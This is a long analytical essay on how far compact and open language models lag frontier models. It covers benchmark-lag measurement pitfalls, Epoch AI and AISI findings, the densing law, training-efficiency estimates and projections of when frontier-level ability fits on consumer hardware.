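Forecasters usually want the forward-looking lag, which is how long a compact model will take to match some future frontier model. Estimates of this lag are biased for recent dates because compact models have not yet matched some of the frontier scores. Suppose frontier models reach ten new scores in January. By October, compact models have matched five of them, after four months on average, but not the other five. Averaging only the completed cases gives a lag of four months. But the other five gaps have already lasted nine months each, so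 the true average is at least 6.5 months.

The last row of the table has the same problem. The gap at a score of 55 had already lasted 6.5 months by mid-August 2025, longer than the average of the completed gaps, so leaving it out makes compact models look quicker to catch up than they were.

One remedy is to record each open gap as "at least" its current length and apply survival analysis, the statistical methods medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Another is to report the backward-looking lag, which has no open gaps because a frontier model has already passed every score a compact model reaches. But this lag describes only the past, so if the latest frontier models have made an unusually large jump, it can't show how long compact models will need to catch up.

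### Errors to check for

If nobody tested the first frontier model to reach a score, the frontier date is too late and the lag looks too short. Missing the first compact model has the opposite effect. In Epoch AI's table, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 has no index score. If it would have reached 20, the lag in the table's first row would be 7.6 months instead of 3.8. For each pair of dates, it is therefore worth checking whether an untested model could plausibly have reached the score sooner.

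Release dates also need a consistent rule. Epoch AI dates o1 to 5 December 2024 in one table and 17 December in another, probably because OpenAI released it in ChatGPT before offering it to developers through its API.

Developers' own scores tend to be slightly higher than independent ones, according to Epoch AI, which used developers' scores only when it had no better source. If the compact model's score comes from its developer and the frontier model's doesn't, the measured lag will probably be too short.

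Hosting can cause the opposite error, making the lag look longer than it is. People who run private tests often run open models through an outside company that promises not to keep the data. A fault in that company's software can lower a model's score without anybody noticing. Running the same model with two hosts is an easy way to check for this.

Compressing models for home use also adds to the lag. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, estimates that a dense model compressed to 4 bits typically scores one to three points lower than the full-precision version that Artificial Analysis tests. On the 2025 version of the index, frontier scores rose by about two points a month between o1 and GPT-5, so a loss of that size would add roughly half a month to a month and a half to the lag. The conversion is inexact because the article's estimate is for a later version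 of the index.

Finally, the first model to reach a score may have done so by luck. Suppose six models would each average 68% over many runs, and a single run has a standard error of three points. Each then has about a one-in-six chance of scoring 71% or more on a single run, and the chance that at least one of the six does is about two in three. Test operators usually run more frontier models than open ones, so luck is more likely to make the frontier date too early and the measured lag too long. Retesting the first model to reach each score would help, as would requiring it to beat the score by more than the margin of error.

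### Epoch AI's study of consumer graphics cards

The main measurement for compact models comes from August 2025. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It used four measures:

| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
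| LMArena rating | 12.4 |

LMArena is a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players.

Epoch AI didn't subtract dates score by score. It fitted a straight line to the best frontier models over time and another to the best compact ones, then calculated the average distance between the lines. If both lines rise at the same rate, the calculation is

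$$\text{lag} = \frac{\text{difference in score on the same date}}{\text{points gained per month}}$$

So if compact models are 12 points behind and both groups gain two points a month, the lag is six months. A line uses all the record-setting models at once, so a single lucky score or an awkward jump matters less. The drawback is that the lag is hard to interpret when the lines aren't parallel. On LMArena, compact models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80, so the distance between the lines depended on the date, and 12.4 months is an average over a shrinking gap. (Whether such trends can last is a separate question.)

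Epoch AI's 6.3-month lag for the index is longer than the average of just under five months from the table of individual scores. The stricter size limit for older cards probably explains some of the difference, and the fitted lines may explain the rest. This kind of measurement is normally uncertain by a month or two, even when two people start from the same data.

The four results are also less independent than they seem. The index includes both exams, so those three measures were bound to give similar lags. LMArena, the only measure that doesn't depend on exam-style tests, gave by far the longest lag. This is a reason not to rely on the six-month end of the range, though it doesn't prove that compact models were a year behind in ability, because voters can prefer an answer for its style.

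Epoch AI adds that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks. The lag in practical use may therefore be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. But someone willing to accept slower answers or heavier compression could run a larger model than Epoch AI allowed, which would shorten the lag modestly.

### What has happened since August 2025

Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement for compact models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists two later studies of lag, from October 2025 and May 2026, but both cover open models of any size. A forecaster who quotes "6 to 12 months" in late 2026 is therefore using a figure more than a year old.

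The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion stored parameters, was released on 25 February 2026 and scores 144.9 on the index. Among frontier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scores 144.6, and o3, from 16 April 2025, scores 147.1. The frontier therefore passed the Qwen model's level in April 2025, a little over ten months before that model came out.

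This lag is towards the upper end of the 2025 range, but it is a single, weak data point. The 90% interval for the Qwen model runs from 141.0 to 151.4, a width of about ten points, which represents about nine months of frontier progress. Another compact model may also have reached the same level earlier without Epoch AI scoring it, in which case the lag was shorter.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* has newer scores, from May 2026, but doesn't compare them with those of frontier models with known release dates, so they can't be used to measure the lag. They do show that extra memory improved scores little at that point. The best model that would fit on a laptop with 128 GB scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Qwen3.6 27B, which needs only about 15 GB for its weights, scored 46.

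### Open models of any size

Most recent studies of lag compare closed models with the best open ones, including models with hundreds of billions of parameters that are too large for an ordinary computer. The lag they measure is a lower limit on the lag of downloadable compact models. Those models are also open, so the first open model to reach a score on a given test can't come later than the first compact one.

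In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag for open models at three months on its Capabilities Index. In its update for January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better.

The "not significantly better" test is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose from four months to six. Dividing the average gap of eight points by the frontier's gain of 14 points a year gives about seven months. The six-month figure is better for comparison with the results for compact models, because Epoch AI's 2025 study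 did not use the lenient test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far open models lag the frontier in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4 to 7 month estimate comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model tested, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier.

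The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on a whole network. AISI estimates that the main simulation, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps but then stalled, getting only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large open model, did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time.

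A longer lag on long tasks would be a bad sign for compact models, since small errors compound over many steps. But AISI treats this comparison as the weaker evidence because it ran only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI doesn't extend its results to other abilities, and it warns that the results don't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A later test gives some reason for that caution. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, another open model, beat GLM-5.2 at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser but was still far behind the leading American models.

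Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the August 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index, about two months after GLM-5.2 came out. Those two months can't reliably be added to AISI's 4 to 7 months to get a current lag of 6 to 9 months for compact models, because the index is broad and AISI's figure comes from hacking tests. Neither source shows how far Qwen3.8 27B lags at hacking, or how far GLM-5.2 lags on the index.

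### Public and private tests

A 2026 analysis applied the threshold method to 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight whose owners keep most or all of the questions private. It set thresholds at regular score intervals, usually every 5%, and measured about 110 lags. Open models of any size were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

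This is probably because developers of open models train more heavily on the public tests. They may fail to remove the questions from their training data, or keep adjusting a model until its score on a familiar test goes up. Either would make a model reach a given public score sooner without making it equally good at new problems. Epoch AI also gives this as a reason its four-month figure may be too low.

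Several other things could have contributed to the difference. The private tests included FrontierMath, the ARC-AGI puzzles and METR's long software tasks, while the public ones included older exams such as MMLU. Open models might do worse on the private set because its problems are harder or less familiar, even if nobody trained on the public questions. OpenAI had access to many of the FrontierMath problems, which may have raised closed models' scores on that test. Faulty hosting would also mostly affect the private tests. The analysis also relied partly on judgement. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, decided which comparisons to reject because of missing models, and the human authors overruled it in several cases.

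A better test of the explanation would use new questions that match an existing public exam in subject and difficulty. If open models' scores dropped more than closed models' scores on the new questions, training on the public exam would be the most likely reason.

No one has measured how much further compact models lag on private tests than on public ones. Applying the result for open models to Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months gives a lag of 10 to 16 months if private tests add about four months, or 12 to 24 months if they double it. Both ranges are guesses. The true difference could be larger for compact models than for open models in general if small models are more closely tuned to benchmarks than large ones, as Epoch AI suspects. For work that doesn't resemble a public test, a lag of a year or more is a safer assumption than six months.

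The lag in paid work could be even longer. DeepSeek R1, a large open model, came out in January 2025 and reached several of OpenAI o1-preview's scores 4.3 months after that model's release. Yet in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, and that it took until mid-2026 for open models to become capable of much of the coding work that customers pay for. They credit GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 with closing that gap, but both are far too large for a consumer graphics card.

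## Measuring improvement per parameter and projecting it forward

A lag measures how long compact models took to match a frontier model that already existed. Forecasters who think a compact model could become generally capable without following a larger one need to know how fast ability rises at a fixed size. Some researchers estimate this rate from the drop in parameters needed to reach the same score, and others from the drop in training computation. Depending on the estimate, fitting the ability of a trillion-parameter model into 30 billion parameters takes from a year and a half to more than six years.

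### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed the best-known measure of improvement per parameter, which they call capability density. They work out how many parameters a reference family of models would need to get the same score as the model in question, then divide by the number of parameters the model actually has:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}(S)}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the model's score, $N$ its parameter count and $\hat{N}(S)$ its "effective" parameter count. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 3.

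A reference family is a series of models that one team builds in the same way at different sizes. Xiao and colleagues trained six small ones, from 5 million to about 830 million parameters, on the data behind their own compact model, MiniCPM-3-4B. Most models this small do no better than chance on the tests, so the researchers couldn't relate size to score directly and used loss as an intermediate step. Loss measures prediction error, and it is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the correct text. Here that text was an answer to each test question, with reasoning steps that GPT-4o had written.

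They first fitted a curve that relates loss $\mathcal{L}$ to the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$\mathcal{L} = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

Then they fitted an S-shaped curve that relates loss to score, using larger and better-trained MiniCPM-3 models:

$$S = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\mathcal{L} - l)}} + d$$

The other letters are constants that the fitting procedure chooses. Running both curves backwards turns a score into a loss $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ and the loss into a size. The answer also depends on how much text the imaginary reference model has read, so the researchers fix that at $D_0$ = 1 trillion tokens:

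$$\hat{N}(S) = \left(\frac{\hat{\mathcal{L}}(S) - bD_0^{-\beta}}{a}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

They applied this to 29 open base models, meaning models fresh from pre-training that nobody has yet tuned to follow instructions. The earliest was Meta's Llama-1, from February 2023. The scores came from five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programs). Finally, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density that any model had reached by each date:

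$$\ln \rho_{\max} = At + B$$

With $t$ in days, $A$ was about 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of $\ln 2 / A$, or about 95 days. The preprint's headline figure is 3.3 months. The published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and has a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, and Gemma 2 9B, which Google released 16 months later, reached about 3, a rise of at least thirtyfold, or about five doublings. In a more direct comparison, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral 7B, matched it with about 35% as many parameters.

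The line follows only the models that set density records, which tend to be small. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the best open models of its time but not one of the densest, because developers can rarely afford to train a model that large as thoroughly as a small one.

### What the doubling time depends on

Parameters have a natural zero, so "half as many parameters" is meaningful in a way that "twice as intelligent" isn't. But the effective parameter count depends heavily on the reference family. Suppose a tenfold increase in size adds 20 points to the score in one family. A new model that beats reference models of its own size by 10 points then has a density of about 3.2. If a tenfold increase added only 10 points, the same model would have a density of 10, and the measured doubling time would be half as long.

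The calculation also extrapolates a long way. A density of 3 gives Gemma 2 9B an effective size of 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the largest model that Xiao and colleagues trained for their loss curve. However, they checked the link between loss and score on two larger models, and it held well.

The formula for effective size also has no solution if a model is good enough. The term $bD_0^{-\beta}$ is the loss an infinitely large reference model would still have after training on a trillion tokens. If a new model's score implies a lower loss, no reference model trained on that many tokens could match it, and its density is undefined. Developers now train compact models on many trillions of tokens, so anyone updating the study may have to choose a larger $D_0$ or a new family of reference models.

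The rate hasn't been constant either. On MMLU alone, density doubled about every 144 days before ChatGPT's release and every 95 days afterwards. Xiao and colleagues attribute the speedup to heavier investment and the larger number of good open models. Extrapolating the rate measured in 2022 would have underestimated later progress, and extrapolating a rate measured during an investment boom could overestimate it.

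The study also leaves out much of what has improved compact models since 2024, because it covers base models without tuning or long reasoning. Its results can't be used to predict recall of obscure facts, which Li found has hardly improved at a fixed model size.

### Where the gains come from

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens. Extra tokens improve a small model without making it bigger, but training a model of a given size on 11 times as many tokens takes 11 times as much computation. Developers therefore achieved part of the rise in density by using more computation in training.

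Better data can raise ability without that extra cost. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of research on training efficiency, argues that data quality probably explains most of the recent gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text. Filtering doesn't require a larger model, but a larger model often writes the synthetic text.

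Distillation always requires a teacher, and it can work very well on a narrow set of skills. DeepSeek used its large reasoning model R1, which stores 671 billion parameters, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the results:

| Model | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
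| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, loses only a modest amount of R1's performance on MATH but much more on GPQA Diamond. Its GPQA Diamond score is less than nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers. The Epoch AI analyst who compiled these scores would be "pretty surprised" if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

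Distillation doesn't necessarily raise density. When Xiao and colleagues compared shrunken models with the originals, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. Several others, including the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, were less dense, perhaps because developers hadn't trained them for long enough. These models date from 2024, and distillation methods have probably improved since.

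In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This doesn't require a teacher model, but the model being trained must already succeed occasionally, which very small models may not do. Epoch AI expects developers to need this kind of training even if they also distil, because a model that only copies another's reasoning is unlikely to reason well in many different environments.

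Architecture can also improve without a teacher, but not every improvement helps on a home computer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a published estimate that mixture-of-experts designs roughly halve the training computation needed for a given result. These designs don't save memory, so looping, as in Inkling 2 Mini, suits compact models better.

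Test-time computation raises a model's scores without changing its size. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on GPQA and MATH as a tenfold increase in training computation would have produced. The R1 results show that a small model can learn much of long reasoning from a teacher model, though long reasoning doesn't strictly require one.

Forecasters can project a gain less far if it depends on a larger teacher model. Distillation helps a compact model catch up with an existing larger model, but does much less to help it surpass that model. The densing law's doubling time comes from a period when large models were improving, and some of the small models in the sample had learned from them. If frontier models stopped improving, compact models could still improve through better data and reinforcement learning, but perhaps more slowly.

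### Estimates of training efficiency

Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level fell by a factor of about 3 a year for models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects similar figures, including a guess of about 4 in 2025 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling prices of open models.

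Estimates from more recent data are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on a common scale, estimates a factor of 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates a factor of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025.

Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so these figures can be converted into reductions in parameters. If a developer uses a tenfold saving to cut parameters and tokens in the same proportion, each falls by a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Every figure in the right-hand column is based on this assumption.

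| Estimate | What it covers | Saving in computation per year | Months for parameters to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 15 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 9 |
| Epoch AI reviewer's best guess | all training | 10-fold | 7 |
| MIRI, low end | 2023–2025, with post-training | 16-fold | 6 |
| MIRI, high end | 2023–2025, with post-training | 60-fold | 4 |

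Even the highest estimate implies slower shrinking than the densing law, under which the parameters needed for a given capability halve every 3.5 months. The two are compatible because developers of small models usually keep the number of training tokens high, or raise it, as they cut parameters. This lets them make the model smaller than the size that would minimize training compute.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training and stopped in 2023, before reasoning models existed. MIRI's figure includes post-training, which has contributed a lot since then. Some of that contribution comes from test-time computation, since a model that has learned to reason at length uses more computation for each answer.

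The choice of models also affects the result. MIRI drew its line through the models that reached a given level with the least training computation at each date. This line measures "catch-up" progress, or how little computation a good developer needs to reproduce an ability that others have already achieved. Distilled models are especially hard to handle. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training computation, but that 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Researchers who count only the small model's computation will record a more than thirtyfold reduction that nobody could have achieved by training from scratch.

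Small samples make these problems worse. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used comparisons of this type and found yearly computation savings from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but it calls the method "quite unreliable".

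Ho and colleagues' statistical approach avoids such extremes, but it wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. The Epoch AI reviewer, who worked on some of these studies, accepts that the objection may be devastating. The reviewer's own guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Any forecast that depends on these numbers should probably have a similarly wide range.

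### Whether small models get the same gains

Ho and colleagues' rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced it. They built small models with and without particular changes, such as newer ways of adjusting the parameters during training, and measured the computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Together the changes saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their individual savings. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000.

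Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI reads their experiments as showing that transformers were about 6 times as efficient as LSTMs at $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule, which recommends increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. It replaced an earlier rule that favoured larger models and less text.

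The researchers extend these trends to the training budgets of 2023 and reconstruct a total 3,360-fold gain. The two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For training runs of about $10^{16}$ operations, the gain over the whole period could be as little as 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives over ten years.

The study is about small training budgets, so its result need not be bad news for compact models, which can be trained with large ones. By the usual approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses $6 \times 30 \times 10^{9} \times 15 \times 10^{12} = 2.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about 200 times the 2023 budget in the study. Google or Alibaba can use that much computation to train a compact model and benefit from inventions that work best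 at scale, but a university group with a few graphics cards can't.

The result matters more for how long the trend can last. The computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If much of the measured efficiency gain came from applying a couple of inventions at ever larger scale, that gain would slow once training computation stopped growing, even if researchers kept working just as hard. A developer with a fixed parameter limit would also have to use the extra computation well, through more text, more reinforcement learning or a better teacher model.

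The exact percentages deserve little weight. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extrapolate to about 100,000 times more computation than the researchers used. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Models have improved over the past year or so without much growth in training computation, which fits better with data playing an important role.

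### Projecting a size

If density doubles every $T$ months, the number of parameters needed for a fixed level of ability halves in the same time. Going from $N_0$ parameters to $N_1$ then takes

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{N_0}{N_1}$$

Shrinking a model from a trillion parameters to 30 billion is a reduction by a factor of about 33, or just over five halvings. At 3.5 months per halving, that takes about 18 months. Getting down to 1 billion takes almost ten halvings, or 35 months. The table repeats the calculation with the slower rates from the training-efficiency estimates.

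| From 1 trillion parameters to | Halving every 3.5 months (densing law) | Every 7 months (10-fold efficiency gain a year) | Every 15 months (3-fold gain a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 16 months | 33 months | 70 months |
| 30 billion | 18 months | 35 months | 76 months |
| 8 billion | 24 months | 49 months | 104 months |
| 1 billion | 35 months | 70 months | 149 months |

Almost all very large open models are now mixtures of experts, which makes the starting size ambiguous. GLM-5.2, for example, stores 744 billion parameters but has only 40 billion active. At the densing law's rate, a 40-billion-parameter equivalent is 15 months away if the starting size is the stored count, but there is no wait if it is the active count. A sparse model usually performs somewhere between dense models of those two sizes, so the formula gives anything from zero to 15 months.

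Large models also tend to be less dense than the record holders. If a trillion-parameter model has only a quarter of the record density, the projection needs two fewer halvings and should be seven months shorter.

Xiao and colleagues add hardware to the calculation. The computing power available at a given price doubles about every 2.1 years, and including this shortens their estimated doubling time to 88 days. Memory is usually the tighter limit for compact models, and it has grown more slowly. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the most expensive MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB through three generations of chips.

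### Osman's and Pateder's forecasts

Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, cites the densing law to support his forecast that one 32 GB graphics card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. Under that law, going from 744 billion parameters to 27 billion takes 4.8 halvings, or 17 months, which fits his estimate of 17 to 18. He calls this estimate conservative, and if 40 billion parameters fit on the card, it would take only 15 months at the same rate.

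For his other evidence, he compares older and newer models, mostly without naming tests. He considers recent 27-billion-parameter Qwen models better than Llama 3.1 405B, which came out roughly 21 months earlier. The Qwen models are 15 times smaller, so the halving time was at most 5.4 months (a small model may have matched Llama sooner). At that rate, it would take almost two years for a 40-billion-parameter model to match GLM-5.2. He also reports that Qwen3.6 27B beat a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model within two or three months, which implies a halving time of less than a month, but the larger model still won several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

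Qwen3.8 27B nearly tied with GLM-5.2 on the August 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index, but the two models probably still differ in abilities that the composite score doesn't capture. If they were equally capable, the number of parameters needed for that level of capability would have halved nearly five times in about two months, which is much less likely. The investor Tunguz, in *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes Neither Does AI*, suggests that small models make up for what they haven't memorised by reasoning more, which would raise their scores on some tests far more than on others.

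Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, forecasts scores on version 4 of the Artificial Analysis index instead of parameters. He expects a model running on a laptop with 16 GB of memory to match Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, by early 2029. He assumes that open models of any size trail the frontier by about four months. Models that fit on a laptop follow a separate, lower trend line. He uses trends like these to estimate when each level of ability will fit in a given amount of memory, assuming laptops do not improve.

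His dates are for equal benchmark scores. He expects equal performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months, which moves the forecast to the second half of 2029 or early 2030.

Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 in June 2026, about 31 to 33 months before Pateder's date of early 2029. At the densing law's rate, the number of parameters needed to match Fable 5 would halve roughly nine times in that period. A 16 GB laptop holds about 15 billion parameters, so Pateder's date would match the densing law if Fable 5 had around 7 to 10 trillion parameters. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the number.

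The lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured in 2025 points to an earlier date. If that lag still held, a model on a 32 GB card would match Fable 5 by mid-2027 at the latest. Shrinking that model from 40 to 15 billion parameters would take about five more months, so it would fit on a basic laptop by late 2027. Pateder may well be too cautious about benchmark scores, though the 2025 lag is old and was measured on weaker models.

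### Full marks, leaked questions and a floor on size

Projections like these become unreliable as scores approach 100%. Suppose a reference family's score follows an S-shaped curve, and a tenfold increase in size raises it from 50% to 88%. One extra point corresponds to about 5% more parameters near the middle of the curve, but to more than doubling the parameter count between 98% and 99%. Near 100%, a few ambiguous questions or a lucky run could therefore look like months of progress.

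Leaked test questions have a similar effect. On the same curve, a model that scores 95% instead of 90% because it saw some of the questions in training appears to have about 2.4 times its real density, which amounts to over four months of progress at the densing law's rate. Constant leakage would raise every model's density without changing the trend much, but worsening leakage makes the doubling time look too short. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models partly for this reason, but they concede that some developers now mix such material into pre-training, so the problem remains.

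The exponential trend also can't continue indefinitely. At a constant 3.5 months per halving, the ability of a trillion-parameter model would fit into a million parameters in just under six years and into a thousand in under nine. Nobody believes a thousand parameters could hold a language model. The formula contains no minimum size, so it can't show whether the trend will stop at, say, 30 billion parameters or 1 billion. The forecaster has to get that limit from elsewhere and end the projection at that size.

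### Why a doubled score isn't doubled intelligence

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* claims that the intelligence of the best open model that runs on a 128 GB MacBook Pro doubles every 10.7 months. It bases this on two scores from version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. Llama 3 70B, the best choice in May 2024, scores 10, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best in May 2026, scores 47. That 4.7-fold rise in 24 months is 2.2 doublings.

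The improvement is real, but the ratio has no clear meaning. An index score is an average of test results, and a model that scores 20 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 10. For example, on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, a rise from 30% to 60% doubles the score but multiplies the points above chance by seven. A new version of the index can also change the ratios, because it may not change every model's score by the same proportion.

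The doubling time also depends on where the series starts. It is 12 months if the series starts in October 2024, when the best score was 16, and 8 months if it starts from the article's figure of 14 for March 2025. But 14 can't have been the best available model's score in March 2025, because the model that scored 16 five months earlier could still be downloaded.

The article then projects a score of roughly 75 by May 2027. Its doubling time gives 102, which is impossible because the score is an average of tests with a maximum of 100. If the score kept rising by 37 points every two years, it would be about 66. The author warns that new architectural ideas may not keep arriving and that the index may change again, which it since has.

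No score on this index marks the point at which a model can do most human work, so even an accurate trend in index points doesn't give a date for general capability.

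## Why some measures show convergence and others a widening gap

Two models can converge on one measure while the gap between them widens on another. In two papers, FutureTech, a research group at MIT, works out when each happens. The first argues that developers with small budgets will end up with models close to the best ones. The second finds that this holds only on some measures.

### Why a small budget might be enough

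*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two hypothetical developers who each start with $1,000 to train a model. The first, which builds the "meek" models, never spends more than $1,000 on a new one. The second multiplies its budget every year and always has the frontier model.

Both follow a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its prediction error) from the computation used in training:

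$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. Even with unlimited computation, a loss of 1.7 would remain, because text is never fully predictable. Doubling $C$ removes about 10% of the loss above 1.7, so each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues assume three constant growth rates. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Both developers get these gains, so the small developer's effective computation grows 3.9-fold a year. The large developer also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, which brings its total growth to about 14-fold. In their model, $1,000 buys $10^{20}$ operations at the start. The formula then gives:

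| Years | Loss, fixed budget | Loss, frontier | Gap | Frontier budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 | $45,000 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | $336 million |
| 20 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 | $113 trillion |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years and then closes, although the difference in spending keeps growing. By their estimate, $1,000 last paid for a leading model in 2017, so the gap for a developer with that budget peaks around 2020. For a developer with GPT-2's 2019 budget, the peak comes in the early to mid-2020s. Under an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the peak comes about ten years after the start.

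A gap of 0.01 is small but not zero. The paper calculates that an ideal observer, who sees the exact probabilities each model assigns, would need about 13 tokens of text when the gap is widest, and about 220 after 20 years, to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts human writing better. Even 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, though a human reader would need far more.

The time lag grows even as the gap in loss closes. In this model, the small developer takes about 1.9 times as long as the large one to reach any given loss. It matches the frontier of year 3 after almost six years, and the frontier of year 10 after more than 19. But Epoch AI finds a fairly constant lag for open models, so their developers evidently differ from the small developer in this model. Their budgets have grown too, and some of them train on frontier models' outputs.

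### A small budget is not a small model

A compact model can take a lot of computation to train. The 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 27,000 times as much as the meek developer starts with.

The argument doesn't directly apply to models with a fixed parameter count, because it relies on effective computation growing without limit. In the densing law's formula, extra training text reduces only one of the two parts of such a model's loss. The loss then levels off above the frontier's, unless developers find ways to make each parameter more effective.

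A second calculation in the paper, closer to the case of compact models, is for a user who can spend only one cent per million tokens on running a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume, based on falling prices, that the effective size of the model this user can afford grows ninefold a year. The gap then closes much faster than it does for the meek developer, until the user can afford the frontier model.

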